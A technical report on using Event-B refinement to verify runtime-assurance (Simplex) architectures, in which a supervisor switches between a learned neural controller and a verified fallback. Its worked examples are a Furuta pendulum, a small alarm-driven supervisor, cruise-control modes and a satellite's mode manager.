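# Formal verification of runtime-assurance architectures that switch between learned controllers and verified fallbacks

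## The architecture, and what an Event-B proof is

In a control system with runtime assurance, a monitor watches the machine while it runs, and a trusted component takes over before the machine violates a safety property. The most common form, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a supervisor that chooses which of the two commands the machine. The unverified controller is called a learned controller when it is a neural network. The learned controller often appears in papers as the advanced or primary controller, the fallback as the baseline, safe or backup controller, and the supervisor as the decision module or safety monitor.

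The untrusted part can be a human pilot, as in the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that American F-16s have carried since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Such a system does not depend on how the pilot flies. Hobbs and colleagues conclude more generally that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. They caution that the mechanism is meant to raise confidence in the whole system, and that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

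### A pendulum with two controllers

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, complete instance of the architecture built around a Furuta pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, a rod swings freely from the arm's end, and the task is to keep the rod balanced upright. The state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The learned controller is a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 769 parameters, trained in simulation, that takes the state as input and outputs a motor command. The fallback is a standard textbook controller that multiplies the error in the state by fixed gains. Both run on one chip in separate virtual machines. The network runs under Linux and has no direct access to the motor or the sensors. The fallback and the supervisor run under a small real-time operating system that has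 direct access to both.

Every 2 milliseconds the supervisor computes a single number from the state. The number is near 0 when the rod is almost balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the estimated region from which the fallback can still recover. At 1 the fallback takes over, and the network gets control back once the number has dropped below 0.1. The supervisor also checks that the network has delivered a fresh command. This check matters because the slowest round trip through the network in 10,000 samples took 3.976 milliseconds, and the control period is 4 milliseconds. In one trial the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard and the network's commands drove it towards instability. The supervisor switched to the fallback, which brought the rod back to where the network could resume control.

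Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented Simplex as a way to install new control software while the plant kept running. It was not designed with neural networks in mind. They demonstrated it on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. The work came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, address commercial off-the-shelf components, which are cheap but frequently updated by their vendors, and some of the new versions will contain bugs. Lui Sha restated the idea for a wider audience in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a technique for combining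 two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

A neural network is much like the buggy upgrade, in that it usually outperforms the simple controller but nobody can predict when it won't. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) credits Phan and colleagues with the "Neural Simplex Architecture", which explicitly pairs a neural controller with a verified fallback. Running several copies of the network and comparing their outputs can't replace the fallback, because learned components tend to share their faults; *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for pairing components that work in different ways. Verifying the network directly also achieves little once the network is large. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite severe problems of scale and specification with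 that approach, and they put a Simplex layer at the bottom of their proposed design for vehicles and robots that use foundation models. Their paper is a research agenda, so the pendulum is better evidence that the arrangement works on hardware.

### Three claims inside the word "verified"

An engineer who says such an architecture is verified may mean any of three things, and the difference matters to whoever approves it.

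The report may mean that the components agree with the declared mode, a property called mode consistency. A mode is one of several mutually exclusive sets of behaviour, such as "network in control" and "fallback in control". Under mode consistency, when the supervisor's record reads "fallback in control", the fallback is running and its commands reach the motor. A mismatch is possible even in the pendulum. Its supervisor runs every 2 milliseconds and the task that sends commands to the motor runs every 4, so the record can briefly read "fallback" while the motor still holds the network's last command. In a machine with a dozen components, each with its own modes, mismatches can arise in many more ways.

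It may also mean that the supervisor switches early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken a safety rule but can no longer brake in time. A supervisor therefore has to act while the state is still in the recoverable set (the states from which the fallback provably keeps the system safe), and it has to allow for whatever the learned controller might do before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for the pendulum would need a prediction one step ahead, since a single bad command could make the state unrecoverable between checks. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. These are sensible engineering reasons, but timely switching on that pendulum has been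 observed, not proved.

The remaining meaning is that the fallback works once engaged. For the pendulum, this depends on whether the estimated region lies wholly inside the true one. Nesti and colleagues sampled the region's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no point from which the fallback failed. They state that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

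Each claim needs its own proof, because each can fail while the others hold. A correct fallback does not help if it takes over outside its recoverable set. A supervisor can switch on time at the edge of a region that was computed incorrectly. Both calculations can be right while the fallback process has not started, even though the mode table lists it as active. Some published work proves one claim and leaves another open. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) built on a method for self-driving cars that produced fallback manoeuvres with a safety proof. They noted that the method did not cover the correctness of the supervisor, and they modelled the supervisor as well.

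The mathematics differs too. Whether a fallback can catch a falling rod is a question about differential equations. Whether a dozen components agree about the current mode is a question about discrete steps and the orders in which they can happen, and Event-B is a method for exactly that kind of question. (It can carry a timing argument as well, provided someone supplies the physics as formulas, which is what Kobayashi and colleagues did.)

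### Event-B from the beginning

Event-B is a formal method in which one models a system in set theory and logic, then proves statements about the model. *Rodin* (Abrial, Butler and colleagues, 2009) describes the open toolset that supports Event-B. The toolset checks models, but does not check whether the running code matches them.

A model has two kinds of component, which Hoang, in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, sets out with a worked example. A context holds what stays fixed: constants, such as the greatest force the brakes can deliver, and axioms about them. Axioms are assumptions, and a reviewer who wants to know what a proof takes for granted should read them first. A machine holds what changes. Its state is a collection of variables, written *v* for short, and its possible changes of state are events. An event has this form:

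```
e  =  any x where G(x, v) then Q(x, v, v′) end
```

Here *x* stands for the event's parameters, which take their values when the event occurs. *G* is the guard, the condition under which the event may occur. *Q* is the action, a relation between the variables before the event, *v*, and after it, *v′*. The assignment `n := n + 1` is shorthand for `n′ = n + 1` with everything else unchanged. A special event without a guard sets the initial values.

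*Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (2015) explains that an event takes no time and that no two events occur at once. Both conventions matter a great deal for mode changes. After each event, the guards are evaluated again. If the guards of several events hold, any of those events may occur next, so a proof has to cover every choice.

An invariant, *I(v)*, is a statement about the state that must hold initially and after every event. Safety requirements usually enter the model as invariants. Rodin uses the machine to generate proof obligations, the formulas that must be proved before the model counts as correct. Each has the form *hypotheses ⊢ goal*, which means that the goal follows from the hypotheses.

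Feasibility (FIS) is the obligation that an action be possible at all:

```
I(v), G(x, v)  ⊢  ∃v′ · Q(x, v, v′)
```

This obligation requires that whenever the invariant holds and the event may occur, the action allows at least one outcome. That is trivial for an ordinary assignment, but not for an action that leaves a choice open. Suppose an emergency-braking event picks any force that is large enough to stop the car in time and no larger than the brakes can deliver. If the guard allows a speed at which stopping in time takes more force than the brakes can deliver, no value qualifies and the obligation correctly fails.

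Leaving feasibility unchecked is dangerous because an action with no outcomes satisfies every requirement on its outcomes. The Event-B wiki's *Revisiting Feasibility POs* describes a bug in Rodin 2.3 that let such an action through. A machine's initialisation required a number whose square is −1, yet the tool discharged the feasibility obligation. Its obligation generator had included a hypothesis that already assumed such a number existed, so the proof was circular. Trusting an Event-B proof therefore means trusting the tool that generated the obligations as well as the prover that discharged them.

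Invariant preservation (INV) is the heart of the method:

```
I(v), G(x, v), Q(x, v, v′)  ⊢  I(v′)
```

Each event has a proof obligation: if the invariant holds and the event may occur and does, then the invariant holds afterwards. Another obligation requires the initial values to satisfy the invariant. Together, these obligations prove by induction that the invariant holds in every state the machine can reach, however long it runs, without anyone listing those states. The hypotheses don't include the machine's history, so they admit any state that satisfies the invariant, including states the machine never reaches. An obligation may therefore be unprovable because of a state that could not arise, in which case the remedy is to add an invariant that excludes that state.

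Refinement is how a model grows. One starts with a machine of very few variables, proves the important properties there, and then writes a more detailed machine with variables *w* together with a proof that everything the detailed machine does was already allowed by the abstract one. A gluing invariant, *J(v, w)*, ties the two sets of variables together. In Hoang's example, a booking system for courses, the abstract machine keeps a set of open courses, a later one keeps a table from courses to their participants, and the gluing invariant states that the open courses are exactly those with an entry in the table. When a detailed event with guard *H* refines an abstract event with guard *G*, the guard-strengthening obligation (GRD) is:

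```
I(v), J(v, w), H(x, v, w)  ⊢  G(x, v)
```

Whenever the detailed event may occur, the abstract event may occur too. This form applies to events that share their parameters; when they do not, the modeller also states how to find the values of the abstract event's parameters. A further obligation, simulation, requires that any change the detailed event's actions make is one the abstract event could have made.

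In all of these formulas the guard of the event under scrutiny stands on the left, among the hypotheses. Making a guard more restrictive adds hypotheses, and extra hypotheses never spoil a proof. An event whose guard is never true passes every one of these checks. It follows that one can always obtain a proof by forbidding behaviour, and a system that forbids enough behaviour is safe in the model and useless or dangerous in the world. Event-B does have an obligation with the guards on the right, deadlock-freeness:

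```
I(v)  ⊢  G₁(v) ∨ G₂(v) ∨ … ∨ Gₙ(v)
```

Deadlock-freeness means that at least one event can always occur (∨ is "or", and the formula omits parameters). *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (2014) lists it separately from invariant preservation, which the paper calls the key obligation. Deadlock-freeness is weaker than it looks, as the example of a small supervisor will show.

### An alarm with no response

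This illustrative example is much smaller than any real supervisor. The abstract machine has two variables. `ctrl` records whether the `LEARNED` or `FALLBACK` controller is in control, and `alarm` is true or false. Initially, the learned controller is in control and `alarm` is false.

```
raise   =  begin alarm := TRUE end
drive   =  begin skip end
switch  =  when alarm = TRUE then ctrl := FALLBACK end
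```

The event `drive` stands for the current controller issuing one more command, which changes neither variable. So far there is nothing to go wrong. The refinement adds a variable `ready`, initially false, which is true when the fallback has current data and is able to take over. One new event sets it to true. Another sets it back to false, and may occur only while the learned controller is in control. The requirement is an invariant, where ⇒ means "implies":

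```
inv1:   ctrl = FALLBACK  ⇒  ready = TRUE
```

If the fallback is in control, it is ready. The initial state satisfies this, since the fallback is not in control. For the event `switch`, Rodin generates an obligation which, by the naming scheme in the Rodin User Manual's *Proof Obligation Names*, carries the label `switch/inv1/INV`. After simplification it reads:

```
ctrl = FALLBACK ⇒ ready = TRUE,   alarm = TRUE   ⊢   ready = TRUE
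```

This proof obligation is false, so no prover can discharge it. In the state where the learned controller is in control, the alarm is on, and the fallback is not ready, both hypotheses hold but the goal does not. The machine reaches this state from its initial state in one step, through the `raise` event, so no extra invariant can exclude it.

Failed proofs are useful in this way. Hoang (2012), in *Proof Hints for Event-B*, remarks that they usually point to a problem in the model and suggest a repair, such as a stronger guard or a missing invariant. The stronger guard is easy to write (∧ is "and"):

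```
switch  =  when alarm = TRUE ∧ ready = TRUE then ctrl := FALLBACK end
```

The goal `ready = TRUE` is now among the hypotheses, so the obligation is immediate. Guard strengthening is also immediate, because `alarm = TRUE ∧ ready = TRUE` implies `alarm = TRUE`. Feasibility is trivial for an assignment. Rodin would mark the model as fully proved.

In the troublesome state, where the alarm is on and the fallback is not ready, the refined machine no longer allows the event `switch`, although the abstract machine allowed it whenever the alarm was on. No proof obligation fails as a result. Deadlock-freeness also holds, because `drive` can always occur. The learned controller, which the alarm was about, keeps driving, and the invariant stays true because the fallback never takes control.

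The other repair that Hoang mentions is to add a missing invariant, which here would be `alarm = TRUE ⇒ ready = TRUE`. With it, the original `switch` can be proved without changes. But `raise` then needs a guard that permits alarms only when the fallback is ready, and a model should not restrict when a sensor can detect a fault. The invariant is therefore justified only if the design keeps the fallback ready at all times. The pendulum nearly does this, since its control task computes the fallback's command in every cycle, even when it is not used. A fallback that must first start a pump or move an actuator to a known position cannot be ready at all times.

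`switch` could also set `ready` to true in the same action that changes the controller. Every obligation would be provable, but the model would describe a machine that prepares its fallback instantly. Because Event-B treats events as instantaneous, anything that takes time needs at least two events, one where it begins and one where it ends, and a named state between them.

So a workable version refines the abstract machine differently. It replaces `ctrl` by a variable `stage` with three values, `LEARNED`, `CHANGING` and `FALLBACK`:

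```
begin_change   =  when alarm = TRUE ∧ stage = LEARNED
                  then stage := CHANGING end

finish_change  =  when stage = CHANGING ∧ ready = TRUE
                  then stage := FALLBACK end
```

The readiness invariant becomes `stage = FALLBACK ⇒ ready = TRUE`, and the event that makes the fallback unready may now occur in either of the other two stages. `begin_change` preserves the invariant because it does not put the fallback in control, and `finish_change` preserves it because its guard requires readiness. The gluing invariant is `ctrl = FALLBACK ⇔ stage = FALLBACK`, so `finish_change` refines the old `switch`, and `begin_change` is a new event with no counterpart in the abstract machine. Guard strengthening requires showing that the alarm is on whenever `finish_change` may occur. The guard of `finish_change` does not include the alarm, so the proof needs one more invariant,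 `stage = CHANGING ⇒ alarm = TRUE`, which holds because `begin_change` requires the alarm and no event in this model turns it off.

An alarm that arrives while the learned controller is in control now always permits a response, ready or not. The obligations above don't establish the stronger claim that the response eventually happens, because `drive` could in principle occur forever without `begin_change` ever occurring. Claims such as "every alarm leads to a switch" are expressed in temporal logic, which describes whole runs of a system rather than single steps, and they need a separate argument.

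While `stage` is `CHANGING`, the gluing invariant makes `ctrl` equal to `LEARNED`, so the untrusted controller still commands the machine while the fallback is being prepared. The alarm must therefore come early enough for the state to remain recoverable until the preparation ends, a requirement that links the discrete model to the machine's physics. If the preparation fails and the fallback never becomes ready, `finish_change` never occurs, and the model as written has no other way to leave `CHANGING`.

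## Write down what a consistent mode is

In the small supervisor, `FALLBACK` was a value of one variable, and its meaning depended only on a readiness flag. A proof of mode consistency needs a fuller written definition of each mode, stating what every component should be doing while the system reports that mode. *Verifying Mode Consistency for On-Board Satellite Software* (Iliasov, 2010) gives such definitions for the software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The software's modes include SAFE, NOMINAL and SCIENCE, in rising order of capability. The definitions carry over to any supervisor with modes.

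### Modes, transitions and entry conditions

The mode logic of a component is a triple: a set of modes, the transitions allowed between them, and the initial mode. This is a graph with a starting point, and by itself it has no connection to the hardware. An entry-condition function makes the connection. It maps each mode to the combinations of component states and local modes that the mode permits, a local mode being the mode of a lower-level component that has a mode logic of its own. One can write it as

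```
Entry ∈ Modes → ℙ(State₁ × … × Stateₖ × LocalMode₁ × … × LocalModeₙ)
```

where ℙ means "the set of all subsets of". Here is an invented example for a machine like the pendulum, with a third mode in which nothing drives the motor.

| Mode | Network's commands | Fallback | Motor takes commands from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEARNED | fresh | ready | the network |
| FALLBACK | fresh or stale | ready | the fallback |
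| STOPPED | fresh or stale | ready or not ready | neither |

The entry conditions of different modes may not overlap:

```
m ≠ n  ⇒  Entry(m) ∩ Entry(n) = ∅
```

The table satisfies the rule only because of its last column. Without that column, a machine with fresh commands and a ready fallback would fit all three modes, and nobody could tell its mode from its components. To follow the rule, the specifier must therefore find something observable that separates the modes. Here it is the source of the motor's commands, which is also where the real pendulum's record could briefly fail to match its motor.

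Under the rule, the entry conditions need not cover every state. The three columns allow 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and the table assigns seven to a mode. The other five include the case where a motor follows stale commands from a network. A machine passes through such states while it changes mode, or enters one when something fails.

When a failure occurs, an error-handling function picks the mode to fall back to. Defining this function tends to expose decisions that designers made without realizing it. In the example, suppose the fallback stops being ready while the network is driving well. LEARNED and FALLBACK both require a ready fallback, so the machine can't stay in one or switch to the other, and the function has to return STOPPED. A designer who doesn't want to stop a healthy machine can relax the entry condition of LEARNED, but the machine will then sometimes run on the network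 without a ready fallback. Either choice may be defensible, but the designer should make it deliberately.

The fault-handling part of a mode logic deserves close scrutiny. *Structuring Specifications with Modes* (Iliasov, Dotti and Romanovsky) cites field experience with telephone switching systems, where design faults in exception handling or recovery accounted for up to two thirds of system failures. *Derivation and Formal Verification of a Mode Logic for Layered Control Systems* (Prokhorova, Laibinis and colleagues, 2011) fills in this part from a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard exercise that lists how each component can fail and what follows. The fault handling then has a documented origin, but it can only be as complete as the list of failures.

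### Why one variable cannot describe a change

Suppose the supervisor keeps a single variable, `mode`, with the invariant that the components always satisfy `Entry(mode)`. To move from SAFE to NOMINAL, a satellite must bring several units into new states, one after another. The invariant fails at some point in this transition no matter when the supervisor updates `mode`. If `mode` becomes NOMINAL at the start, the units are not yet in the states that NOMINAL requires. If `mode` stays SAFE until the end, the invariant fails as soon as the first unit leaves the configuration that SAFE permits.

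The satellite formalisation therefore uses three variables: the last mode the component successfully reached, the target it is heading for now, and the target it was heading for before that, which it may never have reached. From these it derives a status. With `last`, `prev` and `next` as short names, and `<` for "less capable than", the three statuses come to this:

```
stable:      last = prev  ∧  prev = next
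increasing:  last = prev  ∧  last < next
decreasing:  next < prev
```

A stable component is staying in a mode it has reached. An increasing component is moving from a mode it has reached to a more capable one, and a decreasing component is moving toward a mode less capable than its previous target. The values below follow a component that starts moving toward NOMINAL but has to turn back.

| What has happened | `last` | `prev` | `next` | Status |
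|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest in SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | stable |
| New target NOMINAL | SAFE | SAFE | NOMINAL | increasing |
| A unit fails, new target SAFE | SAFE | NOMINAL | SAFE | decreasing |
| SAFE reached again | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | stable |

The third row shows why the supervisor also stores the previous target. In that row, the last mode and the next target are both SAFE, so a supervisor that stored only those two would treat the component as at rest, even though some of its units may already have moved towards NOMINAL.

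### What holds during a change

Entry conditions, and the mode invariants that describe a component while it stays in a mode, come with a guarantee only in the stable status. As an Event-B invariant, the guarantee about entry conditions reads:

```
last = m ∧ prev = m ∧ next = m   ⇒   states ∈ Entry(m)
```

Here `states` is the current combination of component states and local modes. The formula is true at every moment, but during a change it is true only because its left-hand side is false, so it allows the components to be in any state. Iliasov, Troubitsyna and colleagues (2013), in *Developing mode-rich satellite software by refinement in Event-B*, report proofs of mode consistency for a satellite system of this kind. These proofs do not show that the components agree at all times.

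This may matter more for runtime assurance than elsewhere, since the supervisor changes mode precisely when the machine is close to its safety limits. A component that never completes a change, like the small supervisor stuck in `CHANGING`, satisfies every invariant that applies only when stable. A safety property that must hold at all times, such as "The motor never takes commands from both controllers", therefore has to be a separate invariant that doesn't mention stability. The safety case depends on showing that every event in a mode change preserves this invariant, which takes more work.

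Sometimes full consistency cannot hold during a mode change, but a weaker property can. In *The Formal Derivation of Mode Logic for Autonomous Satellite Flight Formation*, Tarasyuk, Pereverzeva and colleagues (2015) model two satellites that fly close together, a leader that orders mode changes and a follower that carries them out. The two cannot change at the same instant, so an invariant that their modes are always equal would be false. They prove instead that whenever the modes differ, the current mode of one satellite is the previous mode of the other, so the two are never more than one transition apart. For a supervisor and its controllers, a bound like this is often the most one can guarantee during a change, and it is still worth stating.

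### A combination that has no status

The three statuses, stable, increasing and decreasing, do not cover every case. For example, a component can have SCIENCE as its last mode, SAFE as its previous target and NOMINAL as its next target. It was descending from SCIENCE to SAFE and received a new target, NOMINAL, before it reached SAFE. It is not stable, because the three values differ. It is not increasing, because its previous target is not the mode it last reached, and NOMINAL is below SCIENCE anyway. It is not decreasing, because NOMINAL is above SAFE.

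This report adds this check, which is not part of the published formalisation. The combination is not an isolated case, since the conditions above cover 15 of the 27 combinations of values that three modes give.

The definitions work because a behavioural rule allows an upward move to start only from a stable state. This assumes that a new target moves the old one into `prev`, and that arrival sets all three variables to the mode reached. The component starts stable. If it gets a higher target, the rule ensures that it was stable, so `last` and `prev` are equal and it becomes increasing. A lower target makes it decreasing from any status, and arrival makes it stable. By induction, it always has exactly one status, and the problematic combination can't arise.

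That argument works only if any two modes can be compared. If neither of two degraded modes is less capable than the other, a move between them is neither up nor down, and the specifier must rank them or give such moves a status. The rule has to appear in the model as a guard on the event that sets a higher target. If it is only in a requirements document, a proof obligation that relies on the statuses being exhaustive will fail, and the person doing the proof will have to work out why again.

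### The alternative: an assumption and a guarantee for each mode

*Modal Systems* (Dotti, Iliasov and colleagues, 2009) proposed a different way to formalise and refine modes, and *Structuring Specifications with Modes* applies it to a car's cruise control. Here a mode is a pair *A/G*, where the assumption *A(v)* is a condition on the current state and the guarantee *G(v, v′)* defines how the state may change while the assumption holds. The specifier writes a guarantee about behaviour instead of listing permitted configurations.

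The case study starts with one mode that lasts from ignition on to ignition off. This mode guarantees that the speed stays below a limit and changes by no more than a bounded amount in one step. Refinement splits it into DRIVER and CRUISE CONTROL, and then splits both of those. The lower modes inherit the two speed guarantees, and all of them assume that the ignition is on.

| Mode | Assumption | Additional guarantee |
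|---|---|---|
| APPROACH | cruise control on, speed outside the tolerance around the target | the gap to the target shrinks at every step |
| MAINTAIN | cruise control on, speed within the tolerance | the speed stays within the tolerance |
| DRIVE NORMAL | cruise control off, no error | cruise control is available |
| DRIVE AND ERROR HANDLING | cruise control off, error, handling not finished | cruise control stays off |
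| DRIVE DEGRADED | cruise control off, error, handling finished | cruise control stays off |

(The printed assumptions of APPROACH and MAINTAIN use primed variables, contrary to the paper's own definition of an assumption. The table follows the definition.)

The assumptions must be mutually exclusive, like entry conditions. They must also be exhaustive, which entry conditions need not be, so every state that the model's invariant allows belongs to exactly one mode. A transition is a single atomic step from a state satisfying one assumption to a state satisfying another. The system is therefore never between modes, and anything that takes time must be its own mode. For example, APPROACH covers the period when the vehicle is moving toward its target speed, and error handling covers the period before it enters either normal or degraded driving.

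Giving a change in progress its own mode has an advantage, because the specifier must guarantee something about the system's behaviour during the change. Under the entry-condition approach, the specification guarantees nothing about that period unless somebody adds an invariant. The disadvantage is that more modes are needed. A supervisor with a dozen permitted transitions, most of them slow and any of them liable to interruption, would need a mode for each situation that could arise during a transition, whereas the three variables record the same facts without new modes. An atomic step can also hide an interval. When a fault occurs while the cruise control is on, the model records the error and returns control to the driver in one step. In a real car, the cruise control continues to act for some time after the fault, and if that time matters, it needs a mode too. The case study assumes an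 idealised car that always responds to commands.

The approach also comes with obligations that tie modes to Event-B events. Each mode has a set of events, and every event in the set must respect the mode's guarantee. At least one event in the set must be able to occur whenever the assumption holds:

```
I(v), A(v)  ⊢  H₁(v) ∨ … ∨ Hₙ(v)
```

This is deadlock-freeness applied to each mode, and it can catch the defect that the global version missed in the small supervisor. If "learned controller in control, alarm on" is a mode with `switch` as its only event, the obligation requires the fallback to be ready whenever the alarm is on, and it correctly fails. If the modeller also lists `drive` in that mode, the obligation holds and the defect goes unnoticed again. But events outside a mode must be disabled while its assumption holds, so leaving `drive` out means the network would have to stop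 driving when the alarm comes on. A reviewer should read the event sets as closely as the formulas.

One of the printed formulas needs correcting before anybody uses it. Iliasov and colleagues require a mode to be implementable, and give the condition as ∃*v, v′* · (*I(v)* ∧ *A(v)* ⇒ *G(v, v′)*). Their example of a mode that should fail has the assumption that *x* is a natural number and the guarantee *x′* × *x′* < *x*, which no next value can meet when *x* is 0. But *x* = 1 with *x′* = 0 satisfies the guarantee, so the printed condition accepts the bad mode. The intended condition is presumably the analogue of feasibility, with a next state for every current one:

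```
I(v), A(v)  ⊢  ∃v′ · G(v, v′)
```

Lopatkin (2013) developed this line of work into a method with tool support in Rodin, described in *A Method for Rigorous Development of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, and tried it on an airlock and a satellite's attitude and orbit control system, so it is usable beyond the cruise control. For a supervisor whose mode changes are slow and can be interrupted, the entry conditions and three variables are still the better base, with a guarantee added wherever how the system changes mode matters as much as which mode it reaches.

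### What the specifier must write down

- The modes, their order of capability, the allowed transitions and the initial mode.
- For each mode, the permitted combinations of component states and local modes, with a proof that no combination appears under two modes.
- For each mode and each failure, the mode to fall back to.
- The last mode reached, the previous target and the next target, with the events that may change them and the guard that lets upward moves start only from a stable state.
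- The properties that hold only when the component is stable and, as separate invariants, those that must hold at every moment.
- Any limits on how the machine may behave within a mode or on the way to one.

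## Build the supervisor by refinement, one layer at a time

An engineer could put everything on that list into one large Event-B machine and start proving. Space Systems Finland, a supplier of satellite software, did roughly this with an attitude and orbit control system, the software that keeps a satellite pointing in the right direction. Its engineers wrote the requirements as an Ada program in less than a month and translated the program into Event-B statement by statement. They stopped in January 2010, after completing the translation. *Final Assessment and Integration Results* (Romanovsky and Jones, 2012) reports their explanation that proving the invariants took too much work. They had proved some, and the rest still looked provable. The archive entry, *Event-B Project DepSatSpec015Model000* (Varpaaniemi, 2010), describes a model with all of its events but only a few of its invariants.

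Researchers at Newcastle University and Åbo Akademi, working with the same company, then modelled a modified version of the system in layers and completed the proof. Iliasov and colleagues published the development in 2010, and a journal version followed in 2013. Their order of work suits any supervisor that sits above several components. The formulas below are a simplified reconstruction that keeps the published order and the names of the main operations, but the event bodies and the four numbered invariants differ from the originals.

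### The satellite's modes and units

*A Symbolic Model Checking Approach to Verifying Satellite Onboard Software* (Gan, Dubrovin and Heljanko, 2011) describes the system's six modes.

| Mode | What the satellite is doing |
|---|---|
| OFF | it has just booted |
| STANDBY | it waits until separation from the launcher is complete |
| SAFE | its attitude is stable and it holds a coarse pointing direction |
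| NOMINAL | it works towards fine pointing |
| PREPARATION | it points finely while the scientific instrument gets ready |
| SCIENCE | the instrument can work, and the satellite stays here as long as possible |

The satellite uses seven hardware units, each with a spare: an earth sensor, a sun sensor, a GPS receiver, a star tracker, a reaction wheel, a thruster and the scientific instrument. A Unit Manager configures the units, and above it a Mode Manager handles the mode of the whole satellite. The Mode Manager does the job of the supervisor in a Simplex architecture.

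### Start with three flags

The first machine has only three Boolean variables, with no modes or units. `stable` is true when the system has settled in a mode. `error` is true when a fault still needs a response. `observed` is true when the current control cycle has collected its readings but the supervisor has not yet acted on them. Initially, `stable` is true and the other two are false. The notation `x :∈ BOOL` means that `x` can become either true or false.

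```
Observe       =  when observed = FALSE
                 then observed := TRUE, error :∈ BOOL end

Mode_Advance  =  when observed = TRUE ∧ error = FALSE ∧ stable = TRUE
                 then observed := FALSE, stable :∈ BOOL end

Continuation  =  when observed = TRUE ∧ error = FALSE ∧ stable = FALSE
                 then observed := FALSE, stable :∈ BOOL end

Recovery      =  when observed = TRUE ∧ error = TRUE
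                 then observed := FALSE, error := FALSE, stable :∈ BOOL end
```

Exactly one of the four guards holds in every state. After an observation sets `error`, only `Recovery` can occur, so no error lasts beyond the cycle in which it appeared. The corresponding invariant is `observed = FALSE ⇒ error = FALSE`, and each event preserves it.

The small supervisor with the alarm lacked this property because its `drive` event could repeat forever while the alarm was on. Here the `observed` flag forces the supervisor to run in every cycle, so the model assumes that the real software does the same. The scheduler must ensure this, and a reviewer should look for evidence of it elsewhere in the safety case.

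Four short events now define the response to errors, and every later refinement must preserve it, so proofs about this machine are useful even though it contains so little detail.

### Replace a flag with modes

The first refinement removes `stable` and introduces the three mode variables from the satellite formalisation: `last` for the mode last reached, `prev` for the previous target and `next` for the current one. With `settled` as shorthand for `last = prev ∧ prev = next`, the gluing invariant is

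```
stable = TRUE  ⇔  settled
```

Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this kind of formula in their vehicle model by keeping all the variables of each machine in the more detailed machine below it. This is simpler, but it leaves the model with a flag that duplicates information in the mode variables.

`Observe` stays as it was. The other events become:

```
Mode_Advance  =  any m where observed = TRUE ∧ error = FALSE
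                             ∧ settled ∧ m ≥ next
                 then next := m, observed := FALSE end

Continuation  =  when observed = TRUE ∧ error = FALSE ∧ ¬settled
                 then observed := FALSE end

Arrive        =  when observed = TRUE ∧ error = FALSE ∧ ¬settled
                 then last := next, prev := next, observed := FALSE end

Recovery      =  any m where observed = TRUE ∧ error = TRUE ∧ m < next
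                 then prev := next, next := m,
                      error := FALSE, observed := FALSE end
```

`Mode_Advance` allows `m = next`, which keeps the satellite in its current mode. Without that case, a healthy satellite in SCIENCE would have no event available, since no mode is higher. `Arrive` refines the abstract `Continuation`, which did not specify whether the system would be stable afterwards.

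These events still have a gap. Suppose an error appears when the target is already OFF. No mode is lower, so no `m` satisfies the guard of `Recovery`, and the machine stops. As in the alarm example, invariant preservation and guard strengthening both succeed regardless. The abstract machine was free of deadlock and the refined machine isn't, so deadlock-freeness needs a fresh proof after each refinement. One more event closes the gap:

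```
Recovery_Off  =  when observed = TRUE ∧ error = TRUE ∧ next = OFF
                 then error := FALSE, observed := FALSE end
```

This event clears the error, keeps the target and lets the satellite try again. Whether retrying is enough depends on what can go wrong while the satellite switches hardware off. If even a machine's lowest mode needs working hardware, as with a drone that has to land, someone must judge outside the model whether retrying is enough.

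The guard of the recovery event in the 2010 paper appears to have the order of the modes reversed. A modeller working from the paper should check that the guard allows a move to SAFE after a fault in SCIENCE, as it must. In the reconstruction above, a reversed guard would make a proof obligation fail in the next step.

`Recovery` leaves the choice of `m` open, and further refinement narrows it. The satellite's requirements rank the possible responses in each mode. For SAFE, Gan and colleagues list them in this order:

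1. An error on the way up to NOMINAL returns the system to SAFE.
2. An attitude error sends it to OFF.
3. A fault in the earth sensor, the sun sensor or the reaction wheel sends it to OFF if no spare is available.
4. Otherwise the system moves up to NOMINAL once it has reached coarse pointing.

In Event-B, a priority list becomes a set of guards, each requiring that its entry's condition is true and the conditions of all entries above it are false. Each guard is stronger than the abstract one, so the refinement holds. Together, the guards must still cover every case, which is the deadlock-freeness condition.

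### Put the layer below behind an interface

So far `Arrive` can occur whenever the system is between modes, but it should occur only when the hardware is ready. The satellite's first model grew unmanageable at this step. A machine in plain Event-B has one flat list of variables and events, so modelling the hardware means adding all of its variables and events to that list.

Space Systems Finland had already met the problem when it developed software for a data processing unit on BepiColombo, the European mission to Mercury. After seven refinements, the formal model had 20 variables, 61 events, 38 invariants and 207 axioms, and filled more than 40 pages, excluding the data definitions. Iliasov, Troubitsyna and colleagues concluded from this experience in *Supporting Reuse in Event B Development* that Event-B needed modules, and designed an extension to provide them.

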